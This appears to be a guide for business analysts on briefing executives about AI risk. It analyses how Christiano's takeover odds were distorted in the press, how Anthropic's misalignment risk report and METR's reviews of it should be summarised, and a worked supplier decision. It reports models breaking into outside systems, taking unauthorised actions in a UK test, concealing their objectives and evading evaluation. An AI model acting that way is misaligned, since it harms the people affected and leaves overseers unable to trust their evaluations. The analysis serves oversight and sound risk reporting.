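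The sentence names an obviously severe event but gives no date, condition, probability or evidence, and it doesn't commit anyone to a policy. That made it easy to sign, much as "serious possibility" had been easy for Kent's colleagues to accept in 1951. Hinton's signature is compatible with two different estimates he has given. He once suggested telling governments that there was a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity within 20 years. In April 2024 he put the existential threat at more than 50%, with no date.

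Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute hold a much stronger view than the 2023 statement expresses. In *The Problem*, Bensinger and several co-authors write that if anyone builds superintelligent AI with anything like today's methods, "the expected outcome is human extinction". They quote the 2023 statement immediately before making this claim, so a hurried executive could easily attribute the claim to everyone who signed the statement.

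### Two laboratory chiefs in September 2026

On 8 September 2026, AI researcher Jacob Coxon publicly resigned from Anthropic, saying that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads work at Anthropic on making AI pursue the goals people intend, then put the chance of AI causing human extinction within ten years at more than 10%.

Days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that large numbers of AI agents acting together might be able to seize control of the internet within six to 12 months unless companies spent more time on safeguards. OpenAI's Sam Altman wrote that AI development should be "slower than it otherwise could be", and that companies should start coordinating on safety without waiting for legislation. The Associated Press reported both statements in *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (ABC7 Los Angeles, 2026).

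On 23 September, Amodei and Altman urged world leaders at the UN Security Council to cooperate on governing AI and warned that it could outpace people's ability to control it, according to Compton and Lachter (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs warn AI could threaten humanity without safeguards*. The headline makes the threat conditional on a lack of safeguards. Amodei and Altman were addressing people who could pass laws and negotiate treaties, so a hotel chain's chief executive who read about it the next morning was reading a request meant for someone else.

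These warnings were about different events. Losing the internet would be a disaster for nearly every company, but it isn't extinction. Amodei's claim was about what AI agents might be able to do, not what they would do. In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, Franzen (2026) discussed the warnings together and summarised Amodei's without the "unless". Franzen is a sceptic who worries more about people using AI to oppress and kill other people, so sceptics, too, can drop conditions. In the Associated Press story, the answer to how reasonable such fears are was "No one knows", which is honest, but an analyst still has to tell an executive what to do.

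### What Christiano claimed in Toronto

Paul Christiano helped invent a widely used method of training AI on people's ratings of its answers. He joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI's non-profit arm, in September. He gave three public lectures in Toronto from 9 to 11 November, and the organisers have put them online (AI Safety Foundation, *The Hinton Lectures™ 2026*).

*Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes the first lecture, which Christiano began with what he called the most important sentence, that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He meant a takeover in which AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in charge, and one person would have as little chance of stopping them as of stopping the US military. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die, and he thought that even if they didn't, humans would no longer decide their own future.

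He said it was hard to put a number on "high risk", but that if AI development continued as rapidly as possible, a takeover within three years was "something like a coin flip". He hoped governments would slow development and make the real figure lower, but he thought the risk would remain "exceptionally high" even then. He also saw "meaningful risk" in the next six to 12 months, though he said much of it was further out.

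Christiano's 50% applies only to development at full speed. He gave no figure for slower development, so an analyst can give an executive only a minimum for the overall probability. For someone who thinks there is an even chance of full-speed development, that minimum is 0.5 × 50%, or 25%. The slower case adds an unknown amount.

A week later, he gave a more precise near-term estimate in the podcast interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026). He put the risk of takeover over the next year at "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly above 10% if developers went ahead at full speed. The two sets of figures are reasonably consistent. A 50% chance over three years, spread evenly, is about 21% a year (1 − 0.5^(1/3)). Christiano expects much of the risk to come later, so his figure for the first year at full speed should be between 10% and 21%.

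His request was also specific. He wanted AI developers to stop improving their training algorithms until their security was good enough to prevent theft, which he thought would take months, possibly six to 12. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that he admitted this view was not widely held and that he spoke as a private citizen. The headline still identifies him by his seat on OpenAI's board, which could make his estimate look like inside information.

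### How the coin flip lost its condition

The most misleading account of the lecture was in Futurism. Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”*, opened by suggesting that a coin toss "may be the best odds we get" of averting a "world-ending" takeover "over the next year or so". Wilkins had shortened the period from three years to one. A 50% risk each year would add up to 87.5% over three years (1 − 0.5³). Wilkins also presented Christiano's figure for the fastest and most dangerous path as the best odds anyone could hope for. The article does quote the condition that the figure applies to that path a little further down, so people who read on could correct their first impression.

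The same article quotes Christiano as giving a "maybe 20 percent" chance that within a year problems with AI will stop people going about life normally. This seems to conflict with the 10% from the podcast, but the 20% includes people who are dead or enslaved and people who suffer "collateral damage", while the 10% covers only a takeover. Both could be his real estimates. However, other reports of the 20% seem to derive from Futurism's, so an analyst should check the recording before using it. The Ukrainian news site 24 Канал repeated the 20% in *Член ради директорів OpenAI оцінив ризик загибелі людей через ШІ за рік* (2026), but the headline on the page was that "we" could be enslaved or dead within a year, with no probability given.

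Press coverage changed another of Christiano's remarks more subtly. He told the audience that "for most people in this room", the most likely reason they would die was an AI accident. Newsweek's headline, *AI accident is most likely reason you will die* (Gibbs, 2026), applied this to the reader, but an 85-year-old reader has different odds from a student in his Toronto audience. Wells quoted carefully but used the subtitle "AI will probably kill most of us", a much stronger claim.

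Cancer causes roughly a quarter of deaths in Canada. If the lifetime chance of dying in an AI accident is p, the chance of dying from cancer would be about a quarter of the remainder, or 0.25 × (1 − p). The two risks are equal when p is 20%. An AI accident could therefore be someone's most likely cause of death at 21%, but "probably" requires more than 50%. Readers of AI 2027 made the same mistake when they took the most likely year for AGI to be a probable one.

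Some accounts kept more of the original. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, quotes both periods correctly but omits the coin flip and its condition. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, keeps the condition but omits the three-year period. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) gives the event, period, condition and probability in a 15-word headline.

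| Account | Event | Period | Condition | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lecture, according to Wells | AI takeover | Three years | Development as fast as possible | "Something like a coin flip" |
| Wilkins, opening line | "World-ending" takeover | "The next year or so" | None | A coin toss at best |
| Field | AI takeover | Three years | None | "High risk" |
| Gibbs, headline | The reader's death | None | None | "Most likely reason" |
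| Mowshowitz | Things "end disastrously" | None | Development as fast as possible | 50% |
| EconoTimes, headline | AI takeover | Three years | Laboratories fail to take proactive steps | Near 50% |

Even the EconoTimes headline changes the condition slightly, since a laboratory could take no special precautions and still not be racing. But the headline does include the condition, so lack of space is a poor reason to leave it out of a brief.

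### How business leaders have responded

The best-known evidence of how executives view such claims is a poll from the Yale CEO Summit in June 2023, a few weeks after the one-sentence statement. The Center for AI Safety reported in its newsletter that 42% of the chief executives polled agreed that AI could destroy humanity in five to ten years. According to CNN, 119 chief executives responded, including the heads of Walmart and Coca-Cola. The 42% combines the 34% who said ten years with the 8% who said five. The other 58% said AI could never destroy humanity and that they were "not worried".

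The famous figure represents about 50 people at one event. Even if the respondents had been a random sample of chief executives, the margin of error would be about nine percentage points either way. The question was about what "could" happen, so someone who put the chance at one in a thousand might have said yes. The three published answers add up to 100%, which leaves nobody who thought it could happen in thirty years.

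CNN reported a second question from the same poll that makes the first harder to interpret. Asked about the "potential catastrophe" of AI, 42% said people were overstating it and 58% said they weren't. Since 58% had also said AI could never destroy humanity, at least 16% must have given both answers. Perhaps those executives were thinking of mass unemployment or fraud when they read "catastrophe", as the Swedish managers had thought of bankruptcy, or perhaps they answered quickly.

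No comparable poll of chief executives from 2025 or 2026 seems to be public. An analyst who quotes the 42% should give its date, because these executives answered before AI agents had broken into servers and before laboratory heads talked about takeovers within a year.

Some companies seem to want to hear the argument. The insurer Manulife was the main sponsor of Christiano's lectures, and the telecoms company TELUS sponsored an evening. On the second night, Manulife's chief AI officer and a TELUS director responsible for AI joined him on a panel. Their involvement doesn't show whether either company accepted his conclusions or changed any plans.

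Many executives will probably ask, as Wilkins does in Futurism, why Christiano sits on the board of a company that builds the technology if he believes this. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reports that he said he was joining OpenAI to reduce the risks. Someone who expects others to build dangerous AI anyway might reasonably take that job. His choice is weak evidence about whether his 10% estimate is right. If the question comes up, an analyst should say so rather than treat the question as an insult to the speaker.

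### What frightening messages do

Research supports the use of alarm more than its critics might expect. In 2015, Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues published a meta-analysis in *Psychological Bulletin* that combined the results of 127 papers, covering 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. The original researchers compared people who saw a frightening message with people who saw a milder one or none.

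On average, the frightening messages moved people's attitudes, intentions and behaviour 0.29 standard deviations in the recommended direction. If you picked one person at random from each group, the one who had seen the frightening message would have moved further about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if the messages had no effect.

Frightening messages worked clearly better when they told people what they could do about the danger. The average effect was 0.43 with such advice and 0.21 without it, or about 62% and 56% on the same scale. The messages also worked better when they recommended something people had to do only once. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which alarm backfired.

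This is encouraging for an analyst who wants a spending cap in the payments contract. The danger is easy to describe, the cap would reduce it, and the executive has to approve the cap only once. But the advice must be both effective and something the reader can do, and a retailer's chief executive has no such option for preventing an AI takeover. An extinction warning would therefore resemble the less effective kind of message in the meta-analysis, with a far larger danger than smoking or unsafe driving.

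The studies also measured persuasion, so a message that convinced an executive that a 10% risk was 50% would count as a success if the executive then did as it recommended. A brief is meant to give readers a more accurate idea of the risk, and these averages don't measure whether frightened readers ended up with one.

Alarm did less well in a study of AI messages in particular. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages on 1,063 people to find out which might get the public involved in politics. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential, while those about existential risk did worst in every demographic group.

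They suggest three reasons: people avoid thinking about their own death, underestimate how fast exponential growth goes, and find it hard to engage with a danger unlike anything they have experienced. The first is hard to reconcile with the meta-analysis, because health campaigns also remind people that they could die, yet often work. A simpler explanation may be that a parent can do something about a child's use of chatbots, whereas hardly anyone knows what to do about extinction.

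Trippenbach and colleagues also looked at online searches. They regard the 2023 statement as apparently the most successful attempt to draw public attention to extinction risk, yet searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides that followed conversations with chatbots. In various polls, though, about 60% of people said they were concerned about losing control of AI. It seems that people can worry about a risk without looking it up, and that they are even less likely to write to a legislator about it.

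They discuss a counterexample in a footnote. The 1983 television film *The Day After*, about nuclear war, influenced public opinion although nobody had lived through a full nuclear war. They answer that people had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many remembered the Second World War. If they are right, warnings about AI may become more effective as people see real incidents. The tests took place before OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed in the summer of 2026 that their models had broken into other organisations' systems, so the ranking of messages could already be different.

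Another worry is that talk of extinction takes attention away from harm AI is already doing. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, published in 2025. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate harms or stressed its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. Throughout, people were more concerned about the immediate harms than about catastrophe.

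These experiments are good evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry. But participants didn't have to choose which risk to spend time on, as a board with limited meeting time must. If directors spend 40 minutes of an hour-long meeting on whether AI will end civilisation, they have 20 left for the agent that pays suppliers, however worried they are about it.

The participants were also mostly students, patients or members of the public, and hardly any were executives. According to March and Shapira, managers notice the size of a loss more than its odds, which gives some reason to expect alarm to affect executives more strongly. But executives also hear many sales pitches that begin with a frightening problem, and may have learned to discount them.

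### Saying too little and saying too much

An analyst who finds Christiano's lecture embarrassing might reduce it to "some commentators have raised longer-term concerns about AI". Each word is defensible, but the executive wouldn't learn that one of the commentators sits on OpenAI's board or that he sees a serious risk within a year. The summary is about as misleading as Futurism's opening line. It is also more tempting to write, because analysts are rarely blamed for toning down a wild claim but may soon look foolish for repeating it.

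Understating a risk and exaggerating it can cost a company different amounts. In the earlier example, a company could spend $40 million to remove the risk of a $2 billion loss. Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 5%, but the wording is so soft that the executive assumes 0.5% and refuses. The company saves $40 million but keeps an expected loss of $100 million, so it is $60 million worse off on average. If the evidence instead supports 0.5%, but alarming wording leads the executive to assume 5% and pay, the company spends $40 million to avoid an expected loss of $10 million and is $30 million worse off on average. Understating the risk costs twice as much in this example, but exaggerating it could cost more if the safeguard were more expensive.

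Exaggeration also makes readers less likely to heed the analyst's next warning. The best evidence is a 2009 study of US tornadoes by Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter, which found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where more of the past warnings had been false alarms. A one-standard-deviation increase in the share of false alarms went with 12% to 29% more deaths. Presumably people in those areas had become slower to take shelter. Nobody has done a similar study of AI warnings, and it would be hard to do one because AI warnings can't be checked within the hour, as tornado warnings can.

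An accurate warning can look like a false alarm. If Christiano's 10% is exactly right, there is a 90% chance that no takeover happens in the coming year, and if none does, many people will say he was wrong. But a year without a takeover is only weak evidence against his estimate. Someone who began such a year thinking the true risk was equally likely to be 10% or 0.1% should end it giving the 10% figure a probability of about 47%, because 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.999) ≈ 0.47. An analyst who reports such a figure should explain this in advance, because the explanation is much less convincing afterwards.

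Repeated warnings that don't call for a decision seem likely to wear out an executive's patience in the same way. If the third quarterly warning repeats the first two, and none includes a request, the executive will probably stop reading before the fourth. It makes more sense to raise the subject again only when an estimate has changed enough to affect a decision, or when the company has a new option.

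### Advice for campaigners

Campaigners' advice on how to discuss extinction without putting people off would also improve a decision brief. The Center for AI Safety's *How to discuss AI Risks* recommends using plain words and real incidents, avoiding hyperbole, and admitting what you don't know.

The rest of the advice is for people who already know what conclusion they want the listener to reach. It recommends starting from shared values, explaining how they came to care about AI safety, and treating the other person's worries as "natural entry points". Someone afraid of losing a job, for example, may be open to the idea of humanity losing control. That is fair in a campaign. But if a chief executive asks how many staff the company will need in 2029, an analyst who steers the conversation towards human disempowerment hasn't answered the question.

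The guide also shows that plain language can still be vague. It reduces the argument to two points without jargon: many experts believe we will "soon" create AI far smarter than people, and there is "a good chance" we won't be able to control it. Both are easy to understand, but two readers could infer dates twenty years apart and probabilities of 10% and 70%.

According to the guide, campaigners should offer hope as well as fear, because fear alone leaves people hopeless. The meta-analysis supports this as a way to persuade people. In a brief, though, the analyst can offer only actions that would really help. If there are none, the executive needs to know that, and may then choose to spend the ten minutes on something else.

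Suppose the chief executive with the payments contract forwards the Futurism article and asks, "Should we be doing something about this?" The analyst could reply:

> The article overstates the claim. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher on the OpenAI Foundation's board, thinks there is about an even chance that AI systems take control from people within three years if developers build AI as fast as they can. For the next year, he puts the chance nearer to 10% than to 1%. Many experts would give much lower figures. In a large survey this spring, the median expert gave a 0.3% chance that AI would kill a tenth of humanity by 2030, although that is a different event. We can't tell who is right, and a year without a takeover would not settle it. Nothing we could buy would protect the company from a takeover. We still advise signing the payments contract only with a cap on what the agent can spend.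 Whether the company should take a public position on slowing AI development is a separate decision, and we can send you two pages on it by Friday if you would like.

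## Anthropic's risk report and METR's review: reporting a developer's assurance

The chief executive who forwards an alarming article about AI will also receive reassurance, often from the company selling the system. Suppose the payments vendor builds its agent on one of Anthropic's models, and its sales team writes that "independent reviewers agree the risk is low". This claim rests on two documents. In August 2026 Anthropic rated the catastrophic risk from misalignment in its models as low. (Misalignment means an AI system behaves in ways its developer did not intend.) On 20 October, three researchers at METR, the testing organisation, agreed. The vendor's sentence is accurate, but it leaves out why METR agreed, which matters more to a customer than the agreement.

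### How Anthropic reached "low"

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers the models the company had on 15 July. The most capable were Mythos 5 and an unreleased system called "Model 2".

The misalignment section covers only the danger that a model with extensive access inside an organisation, such as an AI developer or a government, might tamper with systems or decisions and so make a later disaster more likely, for instance by altering the results of safety research. Its rating does not measure how often a payments agent pays a forged invoice.

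Anthropic divided misalignment by whether it already knew of the problem and how widely the problem would appear.

| Type of misalignment | Anthropic's judgement | Would Anthropic prevent a catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Expected harm is low | Likely |
| Unknown, severe, in most situations | Very unlikely to exist | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown, severe, in some situations only | Expected harm is low | Likely |

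Most of these judgements depend on the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", by which Anthropic means the ability to deliberately get round the checks it uses to evaluate and restrain them. Finding no sign of severe misalignment is good evidence of its absence only if the models can't hide it. Anthropic acknowledged that the models might be better at hiding misalignment, and might recognise tests more often, than it believed.

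A shared assumption can greatly change a risk estimate, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an analyst puts the chance of severe hidden misalignment at 1%, and the chance that the developer then fails to prevent a catastrophe at 10%. Multiplying them gives 0.1%. Now suppose there is also a 10% chance that the model is good at hiding, which would raise the two figures to 20% and 80%. That possibility alone contributes 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.8, or 1.6%, and brings the total to about 1.7%, 17 times the original estimate.

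In February, Anthropic had rated the risk "very low". It raised the rating because of recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), though Anthropic thought the evidence could still support "very low". The February edition, also titled *Risk Report* (2026), had a section on "Sabotage" instead of "Misalignment in high-stakes settings", so the two ratings may not cover exactly the same risks.

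One of the incidents shows how much such ratings depend on where a company has looked. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that staff searched about 141,000 test records and found three cases in which a model had broken into real outside systems. In August, while collecting material for METR, they noticed that they had missed a batch of records. It contained a fourth case, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic did not know about this case when it issued its "very low" rating in February. After finding this case, the company searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

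### What METR could see

METR's researchers call their work "relatively lightweight". Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relied solely on the internal version of Anthropic's report. That version included examples that Anthropic left out of the public one, and these led the researchers to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The vendor's sentence gives the impression that outsiders looked more closely and felt reassured, which is the opposite of what happened on monitoring.

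METR's reviewers still thought the risk was probably low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and to how it had trained the models. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

A finding of low risk provides little reassurance if the method might miss a high risk. For example, say a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and the developer's assessment always rates a safe model "low". If the assessment would also rate a dangerous model "low" 70% of the time, a "low" rating reduces the chance that the model is dangerous only to about 7%. If the assessment would make that mistake 10% of the time, a "low" rating reduces the chance to about 1%.

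Other developers may do no better. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Good scores on alignment tests may mean only that training taught the model to do well on those tests.

The assessment also did not include the records of one serious incident. When Anthropic published its report, it had not yet reviewed a British government test of Mythos 5 with internet access on and cyber safeguards off. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) came out on 23 October, three days after METR's review, and described the conduct as "a severe form of dishonesty".

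Anthropic could have vetoed METR's review or redacted parts of it, but did neither. METR made minor changes after hearing the company's comments and kept its conclusions. Anthropic does not seem to have published a detailed reply. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already promised in September to give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, which would address one weakness of the review.

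### The reason belongs in the sentence

METR's agreement rests more on the models' limited ability to do damage than on the safeguards around them. If the models were safe mainly for that reason, a more capable model needs a new assessment, just as an empty warehouse with weak locks needs one when stock arrives. Vendors advertise greater capability when they offer an upgrade.

"Independent reviewers agree the risk is low" hides this. An executive will probably assume that the reviewers had tested the safeguards and that the result also applies to next year's version. Even careful summaries can lose the reason. The heading in Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, is "METR Questions Risk Report Methodology But Affirms Risk is Low", which keeps the doubt about the evidence but not the explanation. A single sentence has room for it:

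> METR's best guess is that Anthropic's models of July 2026 posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment, mainly because their abilities were limited, so a more capable model would need a new assessment.

The condition may already have been met by autumn. Anthropic released Opus 5 after the report's cut-off date, and on 1 September METR (2026) published a summary of its tests of Mythos 5.1, which covered the model's ability to do AI research. The analyst therefore has to ask which model the payments agent uses. If the vendor has changed models since July, the brief might say:

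> Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in its July 2026 models as low. METR, an outside evaluator, said its best guess was the same, mainly because those models had limited abilities. It did not think the evidence could confidently rule out misalignment. Our vendor now uses a newer model, which this assessment did not cover. The assessment also did not measure payment errors, so it does not affect our recommendation to cap what the agent can spend.

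### Agreement on "low", twice more

METR had previously accepted one of Anthropic's conclusions but rejected the argument for it. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of the February report about AI automating research and development. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR criticised for its framing and small sample. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no".

METR said it would probably have disagreed with the "very low" rating if it had seen only the report. It agreed because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated an important field. A customer who signed a contract in February could not have had this evidence.

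The next review, of 5 November, better shows what the word "low" can leave out. Anthropic gave METR its private report and extensive other data for the *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But it thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, which is AI progress at twice its pace before AI helped with the research.

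Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. The small difference between 1.97 and 2 matters because Anthropic had chosen 2 as the threshold, and its public wording sounded more certain than its private estimate. A brief that said only "reviewers again agreed the risk was low" would omit the possible early warning.

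The public can't check most of this. METR explains in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could publish its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence its evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers speed up, which is a reasonable concern, particularly if fast progress is itself the danger. But Cotra argues that AI evaluators don't have established standards yet, and that other researchers need to see the evidence to develop them. Investors can accept an accountant's opinion without seeing every invoice because accountants already work to such standards.

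### Why a listed risk has no probability

On 26 October Anthropic filed the prospectus for its first public sale of shares. US law requires a prospectus to include "risk factors", which are things that could lose investors money. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counted 93 pages of risk factors in the 335-page document. They include ordinary problems, such as losing key staff, and what Anthropic called "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

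Anthropic's August and October statements about risk are compatible because they cover different systems and periods. An executive could easily read them, however, as telling customers that the risk was low and then telling investors that AI might destroy humanity. The clearest example of the difference is the extinction estimate that Evan Hubinger gave in September. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that he also stressed that the risk from current models was low. He was worried about future systems that AI would help to build.

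| Statement from Anthropic or its staff | What it covers | Period | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk report, August | Catastrophe through misalignment | Models held on 15 July 2026 | "Low" |
| Hubinger, September | Human extinction from AI | Ten years | More than 10% |
| Amodei's P(doom), according to Nolan | AI destroying humanity | None given | 10% to 25% |
| Share prospectus, October | Catastrophic or existential risks from advanced AI | None given | None |

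The prospectus gives no probability because the rules require companies to disclose important risks but not to estimate their odds. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the US Supreme Court held that whether a possible event matters to investors depends on both its probability and its size, so a very unlikely disaster can be important enough to list. A clear warning also makes it harder for shareholders to claim later that the company hid the danger. Lawyers therefore have good reason to list a risk without attaching a number that could turn out to be wrong.

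The length of the list doesn't measure the danger either. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, puts Anthropic's risk factors at 69,800 words and Meta's at 15,600, but this doesn't show that Anthropic is four and a half times as risky. Readers also disagree about the tone. Mills calls these the wildest risk factors in the history of share offerings, while Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complains that the company mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down the danger.

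Before the filing, The State of AI predicted that Anthropic would describe catastrophic risks as ordinary business problems, because securities law is written as if the worst outcome were financial. The prediction was partly right. Ortutay quotes a passage saying that inadequate safety measures could lead to "regulatory intervention, or reputational harm". The filing also included the extinction warning, though customers can't act on it.

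Two less dramatic passages are more useful. Anthropic said its models had become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure alignment "may decline as a result". The August rating assumed that the models can't hide severe misalignment, so this is a reason to expect later ratings to be less reliable. Anthropic also warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. An executive who expects a supplier or its insurer to pay for a very large loss should ask a lawyer whether either could.

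### Questions for assurances and warnings

An analyst can ask the same five questions about reassuring and frightening claims. The right-hand column below uses Paul Christiano's Toronto lecture, in which he gave roughly even odds of an AI takeover within three years.

| Question | Anthropic's "low" rating | METR's agreement | Christiano's warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who made the claim? | The developer | Three outside researchers | A researcher on the OpenAI Foundation's board |
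| What could they gain? | Customers and investors | Continued access to Anthropic; a reputation for rigour | Support for the slowdown he wants |
| What evidence did they use? | Its own tests and records | Anthropic's internal report | His judgement about future systems |
| What does it depend on? | Models being poor at hiding misalignment | Models having limited abilities | Developers building AI as fast as they can |
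| When does it expire? | When the models or evidence change | When models become more capable | November 2029, or sooner if development slows |

The question about gain is the easiest to misuse. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that accountants with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit, and that Anthropic can take away METR's access at any time.

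These are good reasons not to treat METR as a regulator, but they don't show that its October review was wrong. METR described its Mythos 5.1 evaluation as unpaid, and it published a harsh verdict on the risk report even though Anthropic could have blocked publication. If the ties biased METR, they would more probably have softened its criticism than its praise, so the criticism is more credible than the praise. However, an evaluator of dangerous AI may get more attention when people think AI is dangerous, which would bias it toward harsher criticism.

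Anthropic's interests are mixed too. Raising its risk rating could have put off customers, which makes the change more believable than another "very low" would have been. But the company also markets itself as the careful developer, and candour supports that image. An analyst can usually only state the interest in a clause and examine the evidence more closely.

Customers are badly placed to do this. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* that developers of the most advanced AI do not currently give customers a "component safety case", a structured argument, with evidence, that a business could use when assessing its own product. They suggest checking whether decision makers can explain the safety argument, predict what would follow from it, challenge it and revise it. They worked through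 the method for an imaginary robotics company but haven't yet tried the checks on real decision makers.

For a ten-minute brief, it may be enough to check whether the executive can say what would make the assurance stop applying. An executive who has read METR's reason, and not only that "independent reviewers agree the risk is low", would say "a more capable model" and could ask the vendor to give notice before installing one. Christiano's warning needs the same check, because an analyst who has quoted his even odds will need to correct the brief if developers slow down in 2027.

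## A worked decision brief for one company

Fennick Payments, its figures and its two outside advisers are invented, but the research and the events of June 2026 are real. The company has 900 staff, earns $400 million a year in fees, and handles card payments for 14,000 shops and restaurants. It uses software from a leading American AI developer to check every payment for fraud and decide which ones to hold.

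The company in the earlier examples was buying an AI agent to pay the company's bills. Fennick, the company in this brief, moves other people's money, and most of its business would stop within hours if its AI stopped working.

### The decision comes first

The risk team's first draft opened with a page on whether AI might escape human control. A chief executive could have read the whole page without learning what to approve. The second draft opened with the decision to be made: "Our contract with our AI supplier renews for three years on 31 January. Should we also pay $4 million a year for a second supplier?"

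From that opening, the team can see that it has to find out how likely Fennick is to lose its supplier, what the loss would cost, and how much of the loss a second supplier would prevent. The date of artificial general intelligence doesn't matter much for this decision. The chief executive can also see that if nobody decides by 31 January, Fennick will go on relying on one supplier.

### Nineteen days in June

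The risk of losing a supplier is no longer hypothetical. At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US order cutting off foreign nationals from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* announced the same day that the company was disabling both models for every customer, because the order took effect at once and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality.

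The government had learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way round some of Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), weaker, publicly available models found the same software flaws. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and most customers got Fable 5 back the next day, 19 days after losing it. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the outcome "a fragile truce".

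For a company like Fennick, the details matter more than the dispute. Customers had no notice, so only a backup arranged in advance would have helped. Anthropic's older models kept working throughout, and a customer who could switch back to one would have lost little. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, which gave few companies time to depend on it. It came back with a new filter that blocked harmless programming requests more often, so customers would have had to test it again.

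A second American supplier might not have protected Fennick. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its latest model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig told AI companies and their customers to consider whether they need to check users' nationality. If suppliers learn to check nationality, a future order might cut off only Fennick's foreign staff.

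Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reports that some people saw the order as another attempt to punish Anthropic, which had quarrelled with the Pentagon over how the military could use its models. In February President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using all Anthropic models. Others thought Anthropic had invited the order by advertising how dangerous its technology was.

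Fennick's two advisers disagree in much the same way. Reyes thinks June was a political quarrel that is unlikely to recur, and puts the chance that Fennick loses all of its supplier's models for a month or more at 6% a year. Holm puts it at 30% a year, expecting governments to step in more often as AI becomes more dangerous and criminals to attack the suppliers themselves. Both assume Fennick can already switch to its supplier's older models, so neither figure includes a repeat of June.

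### The break-even probability

The earlier break-even probability of 2% was for a safeguard that removed the whole risk. Most measures avert only part of the loss, which raises the probability at which they are worth their cost:

break-even probability = yearly cost ÷ (loss × share of the loss averted)

The team estimates that a month without its AI would cost Fennick $250 million: $30 million in fees, $40 million in fraud and compensation, and $180 million from shops that left for a competitor. The team thinks the same event would also stop a second supplier half the time. In the other half, the second supplier would prevent 80% of the loss, so on average it would prevent 40% (0.5 × 80%).

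4 ÷ (250 × 0.4) = 4 ÷ 100 = 4% a year

Reyes's and Holm's estimates differ by a factor of five, but both are above 4%, so both advisers should recommend paying for the second supplier. For $4 million a year, it averts an average annual loss of $6 million if the chance is 6%, and $30 million if the chance is 30%. The chief executive only has to decide whether the chance is above 4%, not which adviser understands AI better.

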